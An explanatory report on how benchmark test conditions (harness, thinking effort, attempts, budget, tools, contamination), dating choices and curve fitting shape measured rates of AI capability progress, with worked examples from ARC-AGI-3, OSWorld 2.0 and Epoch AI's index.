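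*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that luck can also produce jumps. The study used 200 to 250 training runs for each size of small model, on tasks such as addition, and changed only the random starting values between runs. Near the size at which the ability appears, the runs split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the probability of success rose smoothly with size. Developers usually train a large model only once, so a plot with one run per size can show a jump even though the probability of success changed gradually.

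The split between the groups remained under a continuous measure, the error on the worst token in each answer. This measure removes the sharp threshold, but it still depends on the weakest step and gives no credit for the others.

Two further studies reach opposite conclusions from very different data, but their results are compatible. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training. Sun and Wang, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, examined thousands of models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. An average over so many models would hide jumps that happened at a different size in each.

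*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. That seems right. But most of the evidence for real jumps comes from single training runs or from models far smaller than those at the frontier. This evidence shows that sudden gains are possible, but not that a particular jump in a frontier model's score was one of them. Checking that requires a partial-credit score for the same models on the same tasks.

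### Full completion and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, reports both full completion and partial credit. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered across emails and bank records, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps full completion as its main measure but adds partial credit because the first version's pass/fail scoring is too coarse on its own for tasks this long. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which the scoring program checks against the final state of the computer.

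*RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a self-improving system, writes out the two scores. If sᵢ is the credit on task i, between 0 and 1, and N is the number of tasks, then:

partial score = 100 × (sum of all sᵢ) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The table gives both for several models, including a later result from *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average credit on tasks the model did not finish.

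| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | About 1.1 on average | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |

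The ranking of models depends on which score is used. Qwen-CUA-Max is ahead of every Claude model on full completion but behind Claude Opus 4.8 on partial credit, and GPT-5.5 trails Claude Opus 4.7 by five points on one score but leads it slightly on the other. None of these gaps is reliable on its own. With 108 tasks, the standard error of a full-completion score near 20% is almost 4 points, and the 0.6-point gap between Qwen-CUA-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 is smaller than the difference a single task would make.

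The simple p^L formula fits this benchmark badly. If Claude Opus 4.8 passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints independently 54.8% of the time, it would finish fewer than one task in ten million, but it finished about one in five. Under the formula, finishing that many would require passing about 94% of checkpoints. Success must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, where a model that gets the main idea right passes most of the checkpoints together. For benchmarks like this one, p^L exaggerates how long the full-completion score stays near zero and how suddenly it then rises.

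Task length still matters in the direction the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison fully completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks stayed high. On a benchmark with longer tasks, the full-completion rate would therefore start to rise later, even for the same models.

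The two scores can also show different amounts of improvement from one model to the next. With one action per step, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on full completion but only 0.2 points higher on the partial score. When the models could take several actions per step, the gains were 2.4 points on full completion and 5.9 on the partial score. Sampling error could account for much of this reversal, and it would also affect a rate calculated from two successive models on either score.

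Scores on different subsets of the tasks don't belong in one series either. *RSIAgent* ran only the 82 tasks that work offline, and scored one of them as zero for every system because the task's setup had failed, so neither of its scores could exceed 98.8%.

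## How test conditions change the score

A frontier score depends on both the model and the test conditions. These conditions include the harness (the software around the model), the thinking effort, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. If one of them changes between two records, the frontier can rise even if the models have not improved.

### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

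The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations (compaction).

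OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory matters on this test, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

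ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings with each harness. The table gives the costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | \$50,000 | \$23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | \$38,000 | \$21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | \$48,000 | \$19,000 |
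| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | \$37,000 | \$18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort than with the Standard harness at the highest. Each score comes from a single run of 55 games, so the standard error could be as large as 6.5 points. Noise may partly explain why "none" beat "low" with the Standard harness, but it can't explain a 37-point gap between the harnesses.

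ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve each game and has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels. Its finding that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels comes from tests with the Provider Adapter.

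The choice of harness more than doubles the apparent rate of progress. The previous record was 30.2%, which ARC Prize measured for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 41 days earlier. Astra beat that record by 32.5 points with the Standard harness (62.7%) and by 69.7 points with the other harness (99.9%), so more than half of the larger gain comes from the change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large advance.

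OpenAI objects that the official harness doesn't match how its models run in its own products, where they keep their earlier reasoning. The Decoder describes a related dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already available for Claude. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI's objection has some merit, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more without it than a model trained to take notes. This loss may also change from one generation of models to the next, so even a fixed harness can distort the measured rate of progress.

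ARC Prize kept purpose-built harnesses off the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard at launch because, as The Decoder reported, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who built a system for the task. Such harnesses can change a score as much as the Provider Adapter can. According to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

### Thinking effort

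Most current models have a thinking effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Wang and colleagues measured its effect on FrontierScience. GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% on the Olympiad part at the lowest effort they tested and 77.1% at the highest. On the Research part, it rose from 18% to 25%. They averaged the Olympiad scores over 20 runs and the Research scores over 30, which reduces random variation to about one point, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

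In log-odds, the two gains are 0.48 and 0.42. The frontier score on GPQA, corrected for guessing, rose by about 1.31 log-odds a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If frontier scores on FrontierScience rose at a similar rate, raising the effort setting would increase the score by as much as around four months of progress.

More effort doesn't always raise the score. Wang and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse on the Research part at high effort than at medium. On the ARC puzzles, Claude Opus 5 gained little from going beyond "high". ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both "high" and "max", and on ARC-AGI-2 it gives 88.3% at "high" and 90.4% at "max". On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, by contrast, Astra's scores at different effort settings are up to 45 points apart. Changing the effort can therefore alter the measured rate of progress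 on each test, as well as a comparison between science and reasoning tests.

Published comparisons often mix settings. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" reasoning effort and the other reasoning models at "high". GPT-5.2 then beat Gemini 3 Pro on the Olympiad part by 77% to 76%, but higher effort alone can add 9.6 points, far more than that lead. GPT-5.2 tied with GPT-5 on the Research part, so it might have scored below GPT-5 if both had run at "high".

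The ARC-AGI-3 record also compares models at different settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at "high", the only setting ARC Prize had time to test it at, while Astra scored 62.7% at "max". At "high", Astra scored 54.8%, which reduces the gain from 32.5 points to 24.6. Even this comparison is approximate, because each company defines "high" for its own models.

### One attempt or several

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the share of tasks that two models solved on a single attempt and within four attempts:

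| Counting rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 | 1.8 |
| Any of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | 30.5 | 4.0 |

The gain in points is nearly the same under single-attempt and best-of-four scoring, but the gain in log-odds is more than twice as large under best-of-four because Astra's score is then so close to the maximum. Mixing the two rules is worse, because comparing Sol's single-attempt score with Astra's best-of-four score would give a gain of 43.3 points.

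A simple formula converts one rule into the other if every attempt at every task succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If Sol's attempts were independent, its single-attempt success rate of 55.9% would give a best-of-four score of 96%, far above the actual 68.7%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated on certain tasks, which it fails repeatedly. A best-of-four score can't be converted into a single-attempt score without results for each task.

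Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. That is reasonable for a program that either runs or doesn't, but a chemist given four different answers by a model, one of them correct, may have no way to tell which one it is.

Some tests count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly on every attempt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once.

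Averaging over repeated runs, as Wang and colleagues did, is different again. It makes the score more precise but doesn't raise it on average.

### Fixed and unlimited budgets

More attempts and longer reasoning cost money, so ARC Prize reports the cost of each run, calculated from companies' retail prices. In December 2024, it tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, once with 6 samples per task and once with 1,024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the smaller run scored 75.7% and cost \$2,680, or about \$27 per task. The larger run used 172 times as much computing, which would have cost about \$4,600 per task at the same price per unit of computing.

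Entries to ARC Prize's yearly competition have to be far cheaper. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives a limit of \$50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. Claude Opus 5, which was not held to that limit, scored 90.4% on the semi-private tasks in July 2026. The two results are over eight months apart and come from different tasks, so the budget explains only part of the gap.

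An invented example separates the effect of the budget from that of the models. Suppose someone tests three successive record holders at three levels of spending per task:

| Release date | \$0.20 per task | \$2 per task | \$20 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| July 2025 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| January 2026 | 24% | 50% | 80% |

At \$20 per task, the frontier score passes 50% in July 2025 and rises 50 points over the year. At 20 cents per task, it rises 20 points and ends the year below 25%. The gains are much closer in log-odds, at 2.2 and 2.0, because the 20-cent curve is at an earlier stage. An analyst who compares the first model's 20-cent score with the last model's \$20 score will see a rise from 4% to 80%, which is faster than progress at any fixed budget.

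A frontier without a spending limit can rise because someone paid for a longer run of an old model. A fixed dollar limit avoids this, but the frontier then rises when companies cut their prices, even if the models stay the same. A limit on tokens or moves would avoid that problem, though the computing needed per token varies between models.

Higher effort can cost less. With the Standard harness, Astra's run at "max" cost about half as much as its run at "none". A model that thinks longer about each move may need fewer moves to finish a game, so runs at the same effort setting may differ in cost.

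Benchmark organizers do not always apply their limits strictly. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at \$10,000 per run, and in September 2026 its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carried a note that it shows only systems below that amount. All twelve Astra runs cost more. If ARC Prize had applied the cap strictly, and if Claude Opus 5's run was within it, the record would have stayed at 30.2%. Astra's 62.7% cost about \$475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$13 per game attempted and another \$5 per game completed.

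### Tools, search and contamination

A model with tools can use other software to do part of the work. In one experiment on ARC-AGI-3, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers couldn't run code. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam "with tools", and that score doesn't belong in the same series as scores from models tested without tools.

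A model with web search may find the answers online, so Wang and colleagues switched off browsing for FrontierScience. ARC Prize disables search on its tests because a model's searches could leak the semi-private tasks onto the web. Where search is allowed, evaluators can run the same model with and without it and check the logs for pages that contain the answers.

Contamination can also raise a model's score, because the model saw the test questions or similar ones in training. If later models have seen more of the test than earlier ones, frontier scores rise faster than ability does.

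One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's scores on public and held-back questions. Wang and colleagues published 100 of over 500 Olympiad questions and 60 of over 200 Research questions, and kept the rest for this comparison. It can reveal only large effects. The gap between the two sets has to exceed about 9 points to stand out from sampling error for a model that scores 77% on the Olympiad questions, and about 13 points for a model that scores 25% on the Research questions. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, because experts chose which questions to publish.

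Testing models on fresh questions avoids most of the problem. OpenAI did this in 2026 with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because of concerns that models had been exposed to the vulnerabilities in the original benchmark, OpenAI built a new version using ones from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 78.5% to 5.5%. Exposure may well explain some of the drop, but the new tasks could also be harder, and the scores alone can't separate the two causes. The measured progress between the models also depends on the version, rising from 21.5 points on the original, where Astra reached the maximum score, to 33.5 on the new one.

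ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-3, it expects higher scores on the semi-private games because the public ones are harder. Sol instead scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% in OpenAI's run compared with 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official results. Familiarity with the public games could explain this, as could chance, since there are only 25 public games, or small differences between the two evaluators' runs. The 5.5-point gap is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize accepts when it verifies submissions to this test.

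Keeping questions private helps but has limits. Semi-private tasks can leak during testing, so ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain them and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Models can still be trained on public tasks of the same type, as Gemini 3 appears to have been with ARC puzzles. Outsiders also can't check private questions for errors. The saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from privacy, but it included only four private benchmarks.

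### Scores that developers report

Developers usually publish the first scores for a new model, and they choose the test conditions. Each score in OpenAI's launch table for Astra is the maximum at any effort setting, according to a note under the table. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch listed a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page listed a higher one. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high", so the change probably came from picking the best of six runs.

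OpenAI's headline figure and the like-for-like figure differ by 37.2 points. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so the gap comes from the choice of harness and effort, not from any error or dishonesty in OpenAI's testing. A footnote in OpenAI's table discloses the different harness, but the same row lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

On other tests, the developer's figures match independent ones. OpenAI reports a score of 61.2 for Astra on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and TNW reports 61 from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI may have copied the figure, so the match doesn't prove that its internal tests are accurate. But because some figures match, one can't subtract a standard amount from every score a developer reports.

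Scores can also change after publication. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's score on the new ExploitBench tasks rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reflects an effort level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise, depending on the model version, harness and run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use "benchmaxxing" to mean repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, is less critical, since settings and marking often change in the hours before a launch. He suggests that companies explain every revision.

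Comparisons with a competitor need particular care because the two models may not be scored on the same tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. If Fable scored about 60% on the 113, full marks on the other nine would raise its score by 3 points, and zero would lower it by 4.4. Astra would still lead, but by anywhere from about 2.5 to 9.9 points.

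### The conditions to hold fixed

At a minimum, the scores in one series should share:

- **Questions:** the same version and subset of the benchmark, with the same treatment of excluded or faulty items.
- **Harness:** the same prompts, memory rules and limits on moves or length.
- **Effort:** the same setting for each company's models, or the best result from the same range of settings.
- **Tools:** the same access to code and web search.
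- **Attempts:** the same number per question and the same rule for combining them.
- **Budget:** the same limit per task, in dollars, tokens or moves.
- **Marking:** the same rules and, where a language model grades the answers, the same grader.

Evaluators can't hold contamination fixed in this way, but they can report each score alongside the date the questions became public and the model's training data cutoff.

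When a test condition has to change, the evaluator should run at least one model under both the old and the new version. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The difference between Sol's two scores can't be used to convert other models' scores, because the change added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, on different games. If several models are run under each set of conditions, an analyst can calculate a separate rate of progress for each set and check whether the rates agree.

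## Choosing the models and dates, and fitting a trend

Even when every score comes from the same test conditions, an analyst has to decide which date to assign to each score, which systems to include and which curve to fit.

### Which date goes with a score

The date for each score could be when the developer released the model, when the benchmark came out or when someone ran the test. The model's release date is usually best for measuring a rate of progress, because that is when the model became available.

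The choice of start date matters a lot on GPQA. Epoch AI dates GPT-4's release to 14 March 2023, about eight months before the test was published in November 2023. Counting from publication instead of from GPT-4's release shortens the interval to GPT-5.2 from 2.75 years to about 2.1, and the implied 10-90 time, corrected for guessing, from 3.4 years to about 2.5. Publication dates tend to make progress look too fast because the first models tested on a benchmark are usually older than the benchmark.

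Test dates are more misleading when evaluators run old models. If someone tested ten models from the past three years in a single week, plotting their scores by test date would make three years of progress appear to have happened in that week.

Release dates are also useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fitted trends to earlier models and used them to predict the scores of later frontier models. Release dates gave better predictions than training compute. The best method used the release date to predict a combined ability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was about 8 points.

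A release date can still be wrong if a model has several versions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The article's table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the May version scores 127.2 and a version from 24 September 2024 scores 132.7. The earlier table therefore probably paired the later version's score with the earlier version's date, which dated a record score four months too early.

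### Which systems count

A series of public models tracks what customers can use, while a series that includes unreleased models tracks what developers can build, and the two may rise at different rates. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that included unreleased models and used the company's own version of ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

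The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the interval, but the unreleased models may change how we interpret the speed-up. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but that may be too strong, since METR names only three recent unreleased models.

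Unreleased models also have no release date. The Indian Express reports that the three models finished training between July and October 2026. Dating them by the end of training and public models by release would make the end of the series too steep, because public models also finish training before release. Outsiders can't check the data either. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

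Including programs built for one test can change the start date of a trend. If the brute-force program that won the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 competition counts, the frontier had passed 10% by 2020; otherwise, the start is the date when a general-purpose model first passed 10%. A specialised program can also hide progress by general-purpose models, because the frontier doesn't move until they overtake it. Using a separate series for each kind of system avoids both problems.

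### Four ways to build the series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, built each series in four ways to see whether the choice affected the results:

- **Record-setters at release:** one point for each model that scored higher than every earlier model.
- **Named releases:** one point for each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants.
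- **Daily maximum:** one point for each day, equal to the best score so far.
- **Daily interpolation:** one point for each day, on a straight line between one record-setter and the next.

The record-setter rule gives tiny improvements the same weight as large ones. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5 Pro set a record with a score of 150.3, but its 90% interval, 148.9 to 152.5, includes GPT-5's score of 150.0. Counting only named releases leaves out some of these small steps, but companies decide which models get a new version number.

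With the daily maximum, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose models improve by exactly one index point a month, and five come out over three years:

| Month of release | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 112 |
| 24 | 124 |
| 30 | 130 |
| 36 | 136 |

Averaging the daily values over each year gives:

| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Rise from year 1 to 2 | Rise from year 2 to 3 |
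|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum | 100 | 112 | 127 | 12 | 15 |
| Daily interpolation | 106 | 118 | 130 | 12 | 12 |

The daily maximum seems to speed up by a quarter, although the models improved at a constant rate. It stays flat between releases, so it falls behind the steady trend. When releases become more frequent, it falls less far behind, and this catching up looks like extra progress. With monthly releases in the third year, the apparent speed-up would be 46%. Interpolating between releases removes the effect.

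A line through the five record-setters also rises by the correct 12 points a year. But three of the five fall in the last 12 months, so if the data were noisy, that period would most affect how well a curve seems to fit.

Each daily series has about 1,100 values over three years, but those values all come from five models. An error bar that treated the days as independent would be much too narrow.

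### The first estimate of a 2024 speed-up

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* used 17 models that set records on ECI, from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

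Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and refitting the lines. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. Two lines had a better AIC than a single line in 90% of the repeats.

These intervals don't account for the choice of starting point. Only six record-setting models came before the break, and Epoch AI lists three of them (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG) as unreleased. A straight line through all six rises by 9.0 points a year. Counting only released models replaces those three with OpenAI's InstructGPT and lowers the rate to 8.3. Starting the series with GPT-3.5, which came out seven weeks after InstructGPT and scored 14 points higher, lowers the rate to 4.1. A slower start makes the later speed-up larger, so the evidence that progress sped up is firmer than the estimate of how much.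 Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

Searching for a break also produces false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a similar method and found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also in April 2024. In the paper's tests on simulated data with no speed-up, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Epoch AI researchers worked on both analyses and used overlapping data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

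The earlier analysis also compared only straight lines. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not tested smooth exponential growth, which might have fitted the same scores without a break.

### Eight curves tested on later data

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* addressed this by testing more curves on four metrics. The first two were ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code, with scores corrected for guessing and for ceilings below 100%.

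Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. In the formulas, y is the metric, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, as the data favour | At most one change of rate |
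| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A slow, continuing speed-up |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A rate that grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) | A rate that grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite at time t₀ |

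On METR's metric, a straight line already means exponential growth, because the time horizons are expressed as logarithms. Epoch AI restricted the smooth curves so that a rising trend could speed up but not slow down. The comparison therefore tests for acceleration and provides little evidence about gradual slowing.

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI used expanding-window validation to judge the curves on later scores. For ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with the later scores. It then added one observation, fitted the curves again and repeated this to the end of the data. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's metric, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2.

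Epoch AI measured error as the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. If a curve misses two models by 1 and 3 points, its error is √((1 + 9) / 2), or 2.2 points. Epoch AI calculated the error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance, which prevented it from picking the horizon that favoured a particular curve. Six months is far enough ahead to count as a forecast but leaves enough later data to check the forecast.

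On ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, progress from 2023 onward accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Separating reasoning from non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three metrics. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each metric, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The overall conclusions held for all four ways of building the series.

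WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual limits may explain this. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change.

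Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating metrics are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) because computers can often check the answers automatically. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. WeirdML V2 is itself a programming test, so subject alone doesn't determine whether a metric accelerates.

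The reasoning split describes the change well, but it relies on hindsight. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the first windows for ECI and METR's metric had ended, so nobody could have fitted a line to them then or used the split to predict the change. The split also can't show that reasoning caused the change, because developers began using more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

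The later method improves on the earlier one by testing predictions, comparing smooth curves and allowing a jump. Epoch AI's follow-up, with data from 1 September 2026, fitted one line to 10 non-reasoning record-setters and another to 13 reasoning ones, which gave rates of 6 and 14 points a year. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. If the two lines have to meet, the fit can't include a jump, so the steeper line may start too early. That could be why the earlier analysis put the break five months before the first reasoning models. The early date for Gemini 1.5 Pro may also have contributed.

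The follow-up describes progress since September 2024 as linear. This is compatible with Naam's view, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), that there are no signs of acceleration, and with METR's estimate of 1.9 times. METR's estimate concerns one company, includes unreleased models and compares the period since October 2025 with the one before. According to Infobae, METR itself has warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate improvement because its tasks are easy to check.

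### Why early trends forecast badly

A trend fitted before scores start to rise steeply predicts later scores poorly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites Owen (2024) for the observation that language models' performance is especially hard to forecast at this stage. The paper also notes a possible similar problem in its own results, which probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them.

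The choice of curve can change a forecast substantially. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a test of free-answer questions one year and 7% the next. A straight line through these scores predicts 17% two years after the second, while a logistic curve predicts 51%.

The logistic forecast is also very sensitive to luck. If the first model had answered 6 questions correctly and the second 11, the forecast would be 17%. If they had answered 2 and 17 correctly, it would be 89%. Each of these hypothetical scores is within about one standard error of the model's actual score.

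The same test gives much better forecasts once scores are rising steeply. If the best scores in two successive years are 22% and 50%, the logistic forecast for two years after the second score is 93%. Moving each score by about one standard error, in opposite directions, changes the forecast to 86% or 97%. This range is narrower partly because the ceiling limits how far a high forecast can move.

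A scale without a ceiling doesn't remove the risk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended a straight line from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The researchers chose this date because it was difficult, falling just before reasoning models appeared. Earlier scores contained no sign of the new method, so a better curve probably wouldn't have helped.

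### Stating the uncertainty with few record-setters

Epoch AI's later table has only 11 overall record-setters on ECI between June 2024 and the April 2026 report, and expanding windows don't add any new models to test. Successive windows reuse most of the same scores, so one unusual model can affect many of the errors.

In the April report, Epoch AI therefore checked whether its ranking of curves held up when some data were removed. It left out one model at a time or, in the daily series, a block of consecutive days covering 10% of the data. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test, but it shows when the choice of curve depends on one or two models.

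A forecast should also have a wider interval than a rate, because individual models scatter around the trend. In its September 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI fitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and then added this scatter. Epoch predicts that a model setting a record on 1 January 2027 would score about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. This range spans almost nine months of progress. It is based on the straight line continuing, so it leaves out the risk of another change like the one in 2024.

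Judgement may widen the range further. Infobae reports that METR put the overall speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3 times, a wider range than the 1.5 to 2.8 calculated from benchmark scores.

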